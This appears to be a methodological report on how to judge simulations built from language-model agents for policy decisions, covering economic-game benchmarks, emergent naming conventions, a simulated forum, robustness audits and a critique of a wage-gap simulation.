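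The public goods results show that models can match people in the first round and still diverge from them later. The eight models that matched people in the first round contributed between 48 and 99 per cent in the last round, when people contribute about 15 per cent. Only one model's contributions fell over the ten rounds, and that model started at 15 per cent, far below the human level.

A much simpler program did better. Bin Tareaf ran the same game with a conditional cooperator, a hand-written rule based on the finding that people contribute more when others do. Its contributions fell from 48 to 7 per cent, close to the decline among human players. No single rule matched human behaviour in every game, though. A simple learning rule cooperated about as often as people did in the prisoner's dilemma, but its contributions hardly fell in the public goods game.

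*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found the same failure in one family of models, Qwen 2.5, at sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Human contributions declined over the rounds, while the agents' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. Teo attributes this to the model recognising the type of game, adopting a suitable level of strategic thinking and keeping it, whereas people revise their expectations as they see what others do. The models also ignored which round they were in, so they did not turn selfish in the final round, even though the instructions had announced it.

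### Punishment with the opposite effect

The punishment version is the closest of these games to a policy test because it measures what changes when a group gets a new institution. Among people, the option to punish raises contributions. In SILICA, the same option significantly lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, in one case by 53 percentage points.

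The agents clearly understood that they could punish, since those in the typical model bought punishment in 97 per cent of runs. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment and did not change in the two models that never used it. The 11 models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't prove that punishment drove contributions down. The human results used for comparison also come from a single experiment, though the direction of punishment's effect among people is well established.

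An error of this kind could badly mislead a government that wants to know whether AI companies would keep a voluntary safety agreement longer if members could penalize one another. If the government used a simulation built on one of those four models, it might decide against penalties because the agents reacted to them in a way that people usually don't. Checking the model's first-round contributions would not have exposed the problem.

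### Changing the payoffs to detect memorised behaviour

When a model does match people, it may be repeating what was in its training data about the experiment. SILICA tests for this by changing the payoffs so that the famous result is no longer the profitable one. In the ultimatum game, for example, a player who rejects an offer receives 40 points instead of nothing. People are known to reject offers below about a third of the total. An agent that has memorised this would accept an offer of 35 points, while one that responds to the payoffs would reject it and take the 40.

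Only offers between 30 and 40 points separate the two explanations. In the first version of the test, most models never received such an offer, because each model played against itself. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points. Only one model, a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, rejected nearly everything below 40 and accepted the rest. Two models moved their threshold part of the way towards 40, and two moved it in the wrong direction. Three never developed a threshold, including one that accepted 10 points every time although rejecting would have earned it 40.

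The best evidence of memorisation came from Qwen3-32B. It had no clear threshold for rejecting offers in the ordinary ultimatum game. When rejection paid 40, it began rejecting offers of up to 30, which is the human threshold in the literature, but it still accepted 33 and 37, even though rejecting them would have paid more. The same model also defected in 32 per cent of final rounds, and never in the first nine, in a prisoner's dilemma that Bin Tareaf had altered so that cooperation always paid more. People often defect in the last round of the ordinary version.

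An average rejection rate would have hidden all this, because a model that rejects almost everything appears to follow the new payoffs. The test is still limited, because it compares agents' choices with the profitable choice, and there are no human data for the altered games. Some people might turn down 45 points out of annoyance even if they then got only 40. Passing the test shows that a model responds to incentives, which a policy simulation needs, but not that it responds as people do.

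### The dispute over emergent conventions

The best-known argument about memorised group behaviour also concerns the naming game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and had each choose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five meetings and did not know that they belonged to a larger group. With all four models tested, the whole population still came to use one letter.

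The experiment also shows why testing agents one at a time is insufficient, since such tests would have missed the bias that emerged when agents interacted. When Llama 3.1 had to choose between Q and M with an empty memory, it picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. By an agent's third meeting, the share had risen to 56 per cent, because the model reacted differently to equivalent histories depending on which letter had succeeded. Further meetings strengthened this preference, and populations favoured M.

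Barrie and Törnberg raised two objections. The first is that the program itself reduced an agent's options to the last successful word, which made later agreement more likely whatever the model did. The second is that the models may have known from their training text how such games end. Many of them recognised the type of game and could predict that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg would be more convinced by a completely new game, or by a model whose training text researchers control, though they admit both are hard to arrange.

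In reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that repeating a successful choice works well for two players but can obstruct agreement in a population, since different pairs start out with different names. The models also treated the game as having a single opponent. And when the researchers added enough agents that always used another name, this minority could overturn the established convention. Agents that had simply learned to stick with the winning name should have resisted. These are good arguments that the agents were not acting out a memorised ending, but they do not exclude a subtler influence of training, such as a preference for certain names that all the agents share because they are copies of one model.

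SILICA produced evidence of such a preference almost by accident. Six of its models reached a convention after 50 meetings, the earliest the program could detect one. In the five cases with complete records, the agents agreed in each of the first 20 meetings, always on the first name in the list. Random choices would have matched only one time in ten. Bin Tareaf at first concluded that the models were retrieving a convention rather than negotiating one. But every agent had seen the ten names in the same order, so they might all have been picking the top item.

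Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list. The five models still agreed on the same name as before, but now needed 75 to 129 meetings. They evidently shared a preference for the name itself, and the shared list order had hidden a process of adjustment. Another model took at least 14 times as long as before and failed to converge in one of three runs. Every model that converged was still faster than the standard rule-based naming game, which needed about 2,076 meetings.

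This does not refute the original experiment, because Flint Ashery and colleagues already shuffled the list for every agent at every meeting, and their agents rarely agreed at first. It also does not settle how much published research influenced the models' behaviour. But it does matter for policy simulations. If twenty simulated companies quickly agree on a common standard for AI safety tests, they may do so because one model plays all twenty and prefers the same option each time. Shuffling the options, renaming them and using different models for different companies would help test whether this is the cause.

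Groups of agents also differ from people in how easily a minority can change a convention. In human experiments, this takes about a quarter of the group. Flint Ashery and colleagues found thresholds from 2 per cent, or one agent in a population of 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the convention. SILICA could estimate a threshold for seven models, and none was between 21 and 25 per cent, though two were close at 20. Officials should therefore not use such simulations to estimate how many companies must adopt a safety practice before the rest follow. Flint Ashery and colleagues studied the conventions of AI agents and did not propose this use or present the agents as stand-ins for people.

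### Three tiers of evidence

Bin Tareaf grades individual findings instead of declaring a whole model valid or invalid:

| Tier | What the finding must do |
|---|---|
| 1, exploratory | Appear in at least one model under the standard settings |
| 2, robust | Keep its direction in at least 80 per cent of altered versions, in at least three families of models, and not reverse when the payoffs change |
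| 3, transferable | Also match the human anchor within the margin, through a process in the transcripts that fits the one known from human experiments |

Some of the altered versions for tier 2 present the same information in another form. These changed behaviour significantly in only 8 of 71 comparisons, but the effect was sometimes large. Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Changes of content, such as a more selfish persona, had a significant effect in 56 of 111 comparisons.

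Only the emergence of a convention reached tier 2, and nothing reached tier 3. Bin Tareaf devised the tiers after publishing the analysis plan, so they are best read as a proposal, but the order of the requirements is sensible. A claim about the size of a policy's effect would need at least tier 3 and an anchor much closer to the policy than a laboratory game, since a model could pass every test in the public goods game and still wrongly predict how companies react to a fine.

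### What is known about larger models

SILICA tested models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, the largest with 32 billion parameters, so its results may not hold for frontier models. Larger models matched human behaviour more closely on some measures and less closely on others. In the Qwen3 family, choices in the 11–20 game came steadily closer to the human pattern as model size increased. In the public goods game, last-round contributions fell past the human level, from 100 per cent in the smallest model to zero in the largest.

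Other studies suggest that more capable models may be too strategic compared with people. Teo cites an experiment with a game in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Perfectly rational players would all choose zero, but people guess about 37, and frontier models guessed about 18. Teo also cites findings that models trained to reason contribute less in public goods games. If that holds for current models, simulated AI companies might abandon a safety agreement sooner than real ones would, whereas many of the models in SILICA would keep it for too long.

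The most recent evidence comes from *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), which compares simulated and human results in 15 studies of individuals. Estimates of treatment effects by GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were off by 1.3 to 3.9 standard deviations on average. A much smaller open model was off by 0.8, and a version of it adapted to predict human behaviour was off by 0.22. The frontier models' answers also varied too little, and in one study each model gave identical answers throughout a condition. Better reasoning alone has evidently not made models respond like people. These studies did not test interacting groups, so anyone who wants to use a frontier model in an agent society should first run games such as SILICA's on that model.

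### A simulated forum and a real one

Language models might simulate people better in natural settings, where people mostly talk, than in simple laboratory games. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing 30 simulations of 30 days each with 30 separate 30-day periods from the technology section of Voat, a forum similar to Reddit. The simulations used a model without the usual safety training so that agents could be as rude as real users.

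| Measure | Simulation | Real forum |
|---|---|---|
| Users in 30 days | 610 | 591 |
| New threads | 593 | 569 |
| Users active per day | 37 | 33 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Average toxicity of opening posts (0 to 1) | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Share of connected users in the central core | 19.6% | 5.1% |
| Connected pairs who interact repeatedly | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| Share of all connections held by the top 1% of users, counting each connection at both ends | 7.2% | 20.3% |

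Tomašević and colleagues count the first three measures as matches because the 99 per cent confidence intervals overlap. This is a looser standard than SILICA's. The interval for threads on the real forum runs from 495 to 642, so the comparison could miss a fairly large difference, and the team claims only coarse agreement.

The matches are also the results that the design made most likely. The team had used other data from the same forum to set the number of users, their turnover and their rate of posting. It had also given the agents typical interests and links from the forum to discuss, which helps to explain why 99.6 per cent of the simulated topics had a counterpart in the real discussions. The simulation was much worse at reproducing who talks to whom, which depends more on how users react to one another. Real users gathered around a few very active members and returned to the same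 people. The agents spread their attention more evenly, probably in part because they had no memory of earlier conversations.

The simulation's average toxicity was only moderately too high, at 0.143 compared with 0.119, because two opposite errors partly cancelled out. Its opening posts were almost four times as toxic as real ones, while its comments were somewhat milder than real comments.

These differences would matter for a decision about moderation. Suspending the best-connected 1 per cent of users would remove up to about 14 per cent of all connections in the simulation, but up to about 40 per cent on the real forum. These figures are twice the shares in the table because each connection has two ends. Comparing only the numbers of users and threads would not reveal this difference. Tomašević and colleagues think that memory and a more unequal distribution of activity could improve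 the fit. They chose a small forum with short threads as a favourable first case.

### Choosing anchors close to the policy question

An evaluator can start from the step in the simulation that produces the policy's effect and look for human data on that step. The following examples show how a convenient anchor can differ from a useful one:

| Policy question | Convenient anchor | Closer anchor |
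|---|---|---|
| Will companies keep reporting AI incidents if competitors stay silent? | Managers' stated willingness to report | Cooperation over many rounds in groups whose members see one another's choices |
| Would penalties hold a voluntary safety agreement together? | Contributions in groups without penalties | The change in contributions when groups gain the option to punish |
| How many companies must adopt a safety standard before the rest follow? | Whether groups settle on any standard | The size of minority that has overturned an established practice |
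| Would suspending the most active users reduce abuse on a platform? | Number of posts per day | The share of replies that those users attract, before and after earlier suspensions |

The closer anchors are studies that follow real groups over time or compare groups with and without a change. Checking a simulated policy effect requires the second kind, because a simulation can be within 10 points of the human figure in each condition and still misjudge the effect by up to 20. Before seeing the results, the evaluator should therefore set a margin of error for the effect itself, small enough that an error within it would not change the decision.

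There also have to be enough real groups. The human data Teo used came from 96 people playing in 24 groups of four, so after the first round they are closer to 24 independent observations than to 96. Most of SILICA's anchors come from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, who may behave quite differently from executives with a legal department and shareholders. If the policy concerns companies, records of how an industry responded to an earlier disclosure duty may be a better anchor than a better-controlled experiment with students.

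Testing a simulation on a recent event can reduce the risk that the model already knows the answer. In one such test, He and colleagues simulated the Scottish election of May 2026 with models whose training data ended earlier. When they matched the personas to the people living in each constituency, the simulation gave on average about 9 per cent of a constituency's vote to the wrong parties, compared with about 17 per cent when they shuffled the same personas across constituencies. This comparison shows that the local data improved the result, but not whether the simulation would beat a simple forecast, such as a repeat of the previous election. An election forecast also tests predicted vote shares rather than the predicted effect of a policy, so it would be only loosely related to a question about penalties or disclosure.

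The evaluator should keep the chosen anchor hidden from the team until the simulation is finished, because a match means little once similar data have gone into the design, as happened with the forum's user numbers. Some policies, such as a licensing regime for the few companies that train the most advanced AI models, have no close anchor. Evidence from other concentrated industries can help rule out simulations that get those cases wrong, but each industry counts as roughly one observation, so fitting two or three of them is only weak evidence that a simulation is accurate.

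## Testing whether the result survives changes in design

Even without closely comparable human data, an evaluator can test whether a simulated result depends on choices unrelated to the policy by changing those choices and running the simulation again. Suppose consultants describe each simulated manager in a paragraph and report that a new rule made the managers disclose a fifth more AI incidents. If the increase disappears when someone rewrites the same descriptions as bullet points, it depended on the format of the descriptions, and officials have learned very little about the rule.

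### Robustness and realism

A result is robust if it holds under reasonable alternative designs of the simulation. Robustness is separate from realism, which is how closely the simulation resembles the world. A simulation can match last year's figures with one wording of the personas but miss them with another, or it can give the same wrong answer under every wording. Ye and colleagues complain that researchers have put nearly all their effort into realism, so readers can't tell which findings come from the social process and which from the program's design.

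A perturbation is a deliberate change to one feature of a simulation, made to test whether the result survives. A design-level perturbation changes the substance of the simulation, such as the language model, the network or the rule for who meets whom. A representation-level perturbation gives the agents the same information in another form, such as a list instead of a paragraph. A result may legitimately change with the design, since real industries also differ in who talks to whom, but a result that changes with the layout of a prompt is much harder to justify. In Bin Tareaf's games, changes of form affected the results far less often than changes of content, but a few changes of form had very large effects.

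### One persona in three formats

In the first of two experiments, Ye and colleagues had two agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. The persona described a strategic player who looks for exploitable patterns and wants the highest long-term payoff. They wrote it as a short paragraph, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran each version 30 times with different seeds.

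In their May 2026 paper, the format moved cooperation by up to 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2, about 77 in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. An October follow-up by Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, breaks the figures down:

| Change in cooperation (percentage points) | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
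|---|---|---|---|---|
| From paragraph to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| From paragraph to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |

GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds with the paragraph and 23.0 per cent with the list. Their results with the paragraph and the table differed by only 1.2 points, so a team that compared just those two formats would have concluded that the format hardly mattered. A team that compared the paragraph with the list but used only DeepSeek would have reached the same conclusion.

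The three versions are not perfectly equivalent. The paragraph mentions staying competitive in passing, but the list makes it a separate instruction, which might encourage defection. However, the table contains the same instruction, and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost as often with the table as with the paragraph, so the wording alone can't explain the collapse. An evaluator would also want to know how many replies the program failed to read under each format, because it counts unreadable replies as defections.

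Ye and colleagues also had each agent play against four fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, and copy the opponent's last move. Switching GPT-5.2 from the paragraph to the list moved cooperation by 27 points on average against these strategies, compared with 75 when two agents played each other. Switching from the paragraph to the table moved it by 59 points against the fixed strategies but by 1 point between two agents. Testing single agents against fixed strategies can therefore understate or overstate how sensitive the group's result is to such changes.

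All these figures are levels of cooperation. A policy's effect is the difference between the levels with and without it, so a change in design that shifted both equally would leave the effect unchanged. An equal shift is very unlikely here, because cooperation among the agents with paragraph personas starts at 98.2 per cent. A fine for defection could raise it by at most 1.8 points, compared with as much as 77 points among the agents with list personas. An audit of a policy claim therefore has to run the simulation with and without the policy under every alternative design.

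### Who is connected to whom

The second experiment used the network of a hundred agents who discuss AI regulation. Ye and colleagues built three versions in which every agent had the same number of contacts, but like-minded agents were connected to each other slightly more often in some versions than in others. They measured this tendency on a scale where 0 means contacts are no more alike than chance would make them. The table shows how GPT-5.2 agents then interacted, using the measure r introduced with this network, which is also 0 when mixing is random.

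| Tendency at the start | r after 15 rounds | Interactions within a camp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.142 | 46.2% |
| 0.12 to 0.20 | 0.247 | 54.2% |
| 0.22 to 0.30 | 0.287 | 53.8% |

Modest differences in the starting network thus moved the result from mostly cross-camp to mostly within-camp contact. The result also depended on who held the best-connected positions. The share of contact within a camp was 69.0 per cent when opponents of regulation held them and 75.9 per cent when supporters did. Both shares are far above the 54.2 per cent in the table, although these networks had the same middling tendency at the start. An evaluator would want that difference explained.

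In the May paper, showing each agent ten posts instead of five raised r from 0.247 to 0.277. Neither doubling the agents' memory from two rounds to four nor giving them more frequent turns made a significant difference. For the same model in the October follow-up, more frequent turns raised r by 0.068, while the longer feed raised it by only 0.001. Ye and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons only in October, but that can't fully explain the change, because the October confidence interval for the feed's effect (−0.018 to 0.021) excludes the May estimate of 0.030.

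Memory length still made no difference to r with GPT-5.2 in October, but doubling it raised r by 0.063 to 0.092 with the other three models, so the finding that memory length does not matter holds for only one of the four.

The follow-up also rewrote the personas in this network from bullet points to prose. With GPT-5.2, r fell by 0.194, more than the 0.145 gap between the least and most like-minded networks in May. The agents took the same kind of action in 99.7 per cent of paired decisions but addressed the same person in only 55.1 per cent. Two runs with identical personas would also differ somewhat, because the model's replies are partly random. Still, comparing only the kinds of action would have missed the change.

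### What can be varied

Ye and colleagues organise the possible perturbations into a taxonomy called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations). It has eight design dimensions and five representation dimensions. The examples below apply it to the simulation of incident reporting.

| Dimension | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| **Design** | |
| Model | Use another company's language model |
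| Agent specification | Give managers different goals or experience |
| Internal state and reasoning | Change how managers revise their beliefs |
| Memory and time | Let managers remember ten earlier decisions instead of two |
| Interaction protocol | Have managers decide all at once instead of in turn |
| Intervention design | Send the regulator's warning earlier |
| Environment structure | Change which companies see one another's reports |
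| Population and scale | Simulate 200 companies instead of 20 |
| **Representation** | |
| Format | Turn the persona from a paragraph into a table |
| Instruction hierarchy | Put the rule before the company's goals |
| Wording | Replace "Company A" with an invented name |
| Presentation of context | Show past reports as a list instead of a transcript |
| Sequencing | Let a different manager speak first |

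Nobody can test all of this in one study, and Ye and colleagues don't ask for it. They would start with the features closest to the claimed mechanism, try several values of each, and use more than one family of models before making claims about "LLM agents" in general. TRAILS leaves out the choice of outcome measure, which Ye and colleagues treat as part of the later evaluation.

### The audit card, applied to one claim

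Ye and colleagues propose a five-step Social Simulation Audit Card to connect such tests to a conclusion. Researchers can apply it to the claim that GPT-5.2 agents in the AI-regulation network form an echo chamber.

1. *State the claim* and the property that has to survive. Here, let that be that more than half of all interactions stay within a camp.
2. *Map the perturbations.* For each one, the team notes whether it concerns design or representation, and whether it is context-relevant, meaning that it has a meaningful counterpart in human life or social theory. The starting network is relevant, because real networks differ in this way. The layout of a persona is not.
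3. *Register the audit* before seeing results: the alternatives, models, number of runs and the criterion for survival. Suppose the team requires the whole 95 per cent confidence interval to lie above one half.
4. *Report the sensitivity*, with effect sizes and uncertainty. In the least like-minded network, the interval runs from 45.4 to 47.0 per cent, so the claim fails. In the other two it runs from 53.4 to 55.1 and from 52.2 to 55.3, so the claim survives.
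5. *Scope the conclusion* with one of four verdicts. A claim is "robust" if it survives every test and the tests were broad and precise enough. It is "scope-limited" if it holds only under some of the relevant conditions, and "implementation-sensitive" if irrelevant choices substantially change it. Otherwise it is "inconclusive".

On these figures the claim is scope-limited, as Ye and colleagues concluded in May. But that verdict depends heavily on setting the threshold at one half. The agents belong to three camps, and the reported values of r imply that with random mixing, only about 37 per cent of interactions in the first network would be within a camp. If "echo chamber" means more contact within camps than chance would produce, the claim holds in all three networks.

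The October results could support the opposite verdict. Prose personas lowered the share within a camp by 5.1 points. From a starting share of 54.2 per cent, that drop would leave 49.1 per cent, which would make the claim implementation-sensitive. Ye and colleagues settled on "inconclusive" in October because they had never specified what would count as an echo chamber. That verdict is right for the original claim, and it shows why researchers have to set the criterion before the runs.

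Judgements of relevance can also be disputed. Ye and colleagues class the length of the feed as irrelevant to this claim, but real platforms decide how many posts their users see, and the same paper calls exposure a central component of echo-chamber models. If a longer feed overturned a finding, the finding would be labelled scope-limited if feed length were judged relevant, and implementation-sensitive if it were not. A team defending its result has a reason to prefer "scope-limited", so someone outside the team should assign the labels.

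### Features that matter only in combination

Changing one feature at a time can miss effects that appear only when two features change together. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues avoided this by randomly drawing the settings for each of 595 runs of their simulated social network. They varied seven settings, including the language model, the number of agents and the shape of the network.

The choice of language model mattered most. Agreement among agents fell in 83 per cent of the runs with one model and 36 per cent of the runs with another. But the choice of model explained only 9 per cent of the variation in this outcome, and the next most important choice explained 3 per cent. Much of the variation therefore came from chance and from combinations of settings.

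One such combination involved letting agents see their own earlier survey answers. In populations of 64 or 256 agents, this had no clear effect on the share of mind-changers who joined the majority. In populations of 1,024 or more, it raised that share by 6 to 8 points, an effect that a team would have missed if it had audited only a small pilot before scaling up. The same setting largely stopped the loss of agreement when agents ran on one model, but had no effect when they ran on another.

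In some runs, Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues also gave a biased news source the best-connected position in the network, and the source had no measurable effect on the agents' opinions. Officials can't conclude from this that such sources are harmless, because the signal from one source may have been too weak to register. The study used small open models and had no human baseline, so it shows which design choices change a simulation's results but can't establish which ones make it more accurate.

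### Objections

Every empirical method is sensitive to something. Survey answers depend on the wording of questions, and older agent-based models depend on their starting conditions, so critics can fairly ask why simulations should face a special test. Ye and colleagues agree that other methods have this problem, but reply that other fields have developed routines for dealing with it, such as publishing the result under every defensible analysis. Agent societies are often not described fully enough to apply such a routine. *ODD+LLM* (2026) reviews 28 published simulations to see whether an outsider could rebuild them without guessing, and finds that papers routinely neglect the secondary models that work alongside the agents. It also builds several plausible versions of one naming game. The agents in every version settled on a common name, but the name varied between versions, and the version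 with first-person prompts differed clearly from all the others.

Cummins's work on survey personas suggests that a team would find it difficult to pick the version that best matches people and ignore the rest. Across 252 configurations, those that did well on one measure of agreement with human data often did poorly on another, so "best" depends on the measure.

Computing time is a more practical objection. Running each of Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues' 1,024 combinations 30 times, at 2 to 11 hours per run, would take one graphics processor 7 to 39 years. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) accepts that exhaustive testing is infeasible and recommends starting from hypotheses about what controls the result, then choosing tests that could refute them. If consultants say that managers stopped reporting because they saw competitors stay silent,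 the first tests should change what managers see and how the prompt describes it. Ye and colleagues also recommend that every team list what it left untested, so that others can test it.

The most serious objection is that a stable result can still be false. Models trained on similar text may share an error that persists through every change of wording. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* reconstructs two experiments that told people how many others supported action on climate change. Beliefs about what others think moved by 0.351 standard deviations among the human participants but by only 0.065 among people simulated with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The simulations produced more than 50,000 valid answers across the two experiments, and collecting more would have made the estimate more precise but no closer to the human effect.

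Extra runs also can't make up for a small human study. Showing that a simulated effect lies within 0.1 standard deviations of the human one takes about 540 people in each group of the human experiment, however many agents the team simulates. Ye and colleagues accept that robustness does not replace comparison with people. The audit is useful mainly for rejecting claims. If a policy effect vanishes when someone reformats a persona, researchers can reject it without an expensive human study and save that money for testing effects that survive.

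### How much testing a policy claim needs

Thirty runs per condition has become a common working number. Ye and colleagues used it, as did Tomašević and colleagues for their simulated forum and Bin Tareaf for the unaltered versions of the repeated games. None of them shows that thirty is enough for a policy claim. The number needed depends on how much runs vary and on how large a change would matter. To check whether a policy's effect differs between two designs, the team needs four sets of runs, with and without the policy in each design. If the runs are independent, the 95 per cent margin of error for the difference between the two effects is

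margin = 1.96 × 2s / √n

where s is the standard deviation between runs and n is the number of runs in each set. If the share of incidents reported varies by 5 points from run to run, thirty runs give a margin of 3.6 points. Getting it down to 2 points takes 96 runs. Thirty is therefore a sensible pilot, from which the team can estimate s and calculate the rest.

Testing four models from different developers seems a reasonable minimum. Three of the four models in the prisoner's dilemma were highly sensitive to the format, so a team that picked one of them at random had a one in four chance of missing the problem. If only a quarter of all models were sensitive, a team that picked four at random would still miss it 32 per cent of the time. The models tested have to include the same version of the model that the consultants used.

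Two wordings are too few, as the paragraph and the table showed with GPT-5.2. Five versions each of the persona, the policy text and the instructions would be a defensible minimum. One original version, four alternatives for each text and perhaps five changes of design make 18 versions. Running each version 30 times with the policy and 30 times without it, on each of four models, takes 4,320 runs, or about 1.9 million decisions in a network the size of Ye and colleagues'. This is expensive, but far less so than a full grid, and a team can start with the versions most likely to undermine the claim.

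These minimums are a judgement, because the sources give no number of models or wordings for a policy claim. Ye and colleagues ask for "multiple frontier models" and for several alternatives along each dimension. They let each team decide how much variation in the result to tolerate, and an official should set that limit by asking how far the effect could move before the decision changed. If a reporting rule is worth adopting only if it raises disclosure by at least 10 points, a drop in the effect from 20 points to 15 is tolerable, but a drop from 12 to 7 is not.

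The card also has no rule for combining results from models that disagree. Suppose the reporting rule works in simulations with three models and backfires with a fourth. Averaging the effects would treat the models as a random sample, which they are not, and a majority vote would hide the evidence that the rule could backfire. The team should report all four effects and examine the fourth model's transcripts to find out why its result differs. Until the team can explain the reversal, the official has no reliable estimate of even the direction of the effect.

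## Judging simulations of AI's effect on jobs and incomes

*Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 Chinese workers over five years of AI shocks, and discloses enough for an outsider to audit the simulation line by line. At the start, the best-paid tenth earned 5.27 times as much as the worst-paid tenth. After five years the ratio had risen to 7.66 in the main run, and a training subsidy for low-paid workers reduced it somewhat.

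### What the rules fix and what the model chooses

The simulated workers have routine, manual, cognitive or managerial jobs with low, medium or high exposure to AI. Fixed rules turn their decisions into pay and employment:

| Rule | Basis for the number |
|---|---|
| Workers in highly exposed jobs have a 54% chance of moving or leaving, and a 46% chance of staying | An estimate that about 54% of Chinese jobs could be at risk from AI over the coming decades |
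| Staying in such a job cuts pay by 25% | Research on earnings after people lose a job |
| A successful skill upgrade raises pay by 21% | The pay gap between workers with AI skills and the average |
| A failed upgrade costs 5% of a year's pay | An assumption about income lost while learning |
| 3% of workers are laid off each year | A US survey of job turnover |
| An unemployed worker who looks for a job has a 57% chance of finding one | A baseline value that Hu and colleagues later vary |

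The first three numbers come from published research, but none measures what the rule uses it for. The 54 per cent is a share of all jobs over several decades, but the simulation applies it to every highly exposed worker every year. If 54 per cent of jobs disappeared at a steady rate over twenty years, the annual loss would be about 4 per cent. The 25 per cent comes from research on people who lost their jobs, but the rule uses it to cut the pay of people who keep theirs. The 21 per cent is the pay gap between workers with AI skills and workers in general, and those with AI skills might have earned more anyway. The simulation treats it as a raise that a worker can win again each year, so five successes multiply pay by 2.6.

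The simulation has no firms, and therefore no vacancies, labour demand or wage bargaining. A job-seeker's chances do not depend on how many others are looking, so the simulation cannot produce mass unemployment through competition for scarce jobs. Agents can also become managers without any employer needing one, and the number of managers rose from 97 to 139 while routine employment fell from 276 to 100.

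The language model, GLM-4-Flash in the main run, makes the workers' decisions. Each year it receives a worker's age group, occupation, salary and exposure to AI. For an employed worker, it outputs one word: Upgrade, Migrate, Exit or Resist (staying put). For an unemployed worker, it chooses between looking for a job and not looking. If a worker moves or looks for a job, it also chooses a type of job to aim for. The agents do not talk to one another, so the exercise is closer to a repeated survey than to an agent society.

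Several of these choices are less free than they look. The prompt for a highly exposed worker reads "Your job is being rapidly replaced by AI" and adds that the worker feels anxious every day, so the agent is reacting to a fear that the prompt supplied. The word "Resist" makes staying sound obstinate. It is also unclear how the model's choice fits with the 54 per cent rule, because 54 per cent for leaving and 46 per cent for staying add up to 100, with nothing left for upgrading.

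In the main run, the number of workers in highly exposed jobs fell from 180 to 1. Hu and colleagues cite this shift as evidence that a language model makes agents more flexible than rules would. But if 54 per cent of the remaining workers left each year and nobody replaced them, only about 4 of the original 180 would be left after five years, so that rule alone could explain nearly all of the decline.

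### Where the wider pay gap comes from

Hu and colleagues also ran the simulation 30 times with AI shocks and 30 times without them, then repeated both sets with workers who chose at random among the permitted actions. These comparisons are the most useful part of the study because they let a reader break the headline result into parts. The table is based on the assumption that all these runs started from the same ratio as the main run.

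| Who decides | AI shocks | Ratio after five years | Rise from 5.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | No | 5.77 | 0.50 |
| Random choice | Yes | 5.68 | 0.41 |
| Language model | No | 6.40 | 1.13 |
| Language model | Yes | 7.31 | 2.04 |

When the language model makes the decisions, 1.13 of the 2.04 points (55 per cent) appear without any AI shock. The shocks add the other 0.91, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.16, so chance does not plausibly explain that part. But when workers choose at random, the shocks change the ratio by −0.09, with a margin of error of 0.19, which is indistinguishable from zero.

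The whole simulated effect of AI on the pay gap therefore depends on the decisions the language model generates for workers, and Hu and colleagues have no human data for those decisions. The starting population closely matched official statistics on age, occupation, pay and exposure to AI, but this shows mainly that the sampling worked, because they had drawn the agents from those same statistics. They did not compare the simulated workers' decisions or the later changes in pay with anything observed in China.

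A large part of the widening comes from higher pay in the best-paid tenth, where the average rose 53 per cent in the main run, from 247,000 to 379,000 yuan. The average in the worst-paid tenth rose from 47,000 to 50,000. The repeatable 21 per cent raise can't be the only cause. The ratio generally rose with the size of the raise, but it stayed above 5.27 even when upgrading brought no raise.

The random workers are a somewhat unfair comparison, because when they have a job they try to upgrade only a quarter of the time. In the main run, the language model tried to upgrade about 70 per cent of the time, making 3,289 attempts among roughly 930 employed workers over five years. A better control would choose each action as often as the language model does but assign the actions to workers at random. It would show whether the gap widens because of who upgrades or because so many workers do.

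Three other models also produced a wider gap, and Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the finding is robust. The ratios were 7.66 with GLM-4-Flash, 8.78 with Qwen3, 9.49 with Llama 3.1 and 9.82 with DeepSeek-V4. Each ratio comes from a single run, but the spread of 2.16 points is more than twice the estimated effect of AI. The gap also widens without AI, so a rising ratio in four models is weak evidence that AI caused the rise. Testing that claim would require running all four models with and without the shocks and comparing the differences.

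### Nearly everyone takes the training subsidy

In the policy experiment, simulated workers who earn less than 80,000 yuan a year can receive 3,000 yuan for training in AI skills. Each year, between 93.0 and 97.1 per cent of them accept. Take-up among real people was much lower in a Swiss experiment that Schwerdt, Messer and colleagues reported in 2012, where fewer than one in five of the adults who received a training voucher used it. The comparison is loose because those adults were not facing an AI shock, but a ministry that budgeted for 95 per cent take-up could be planning for several times as many trainees as it would get.

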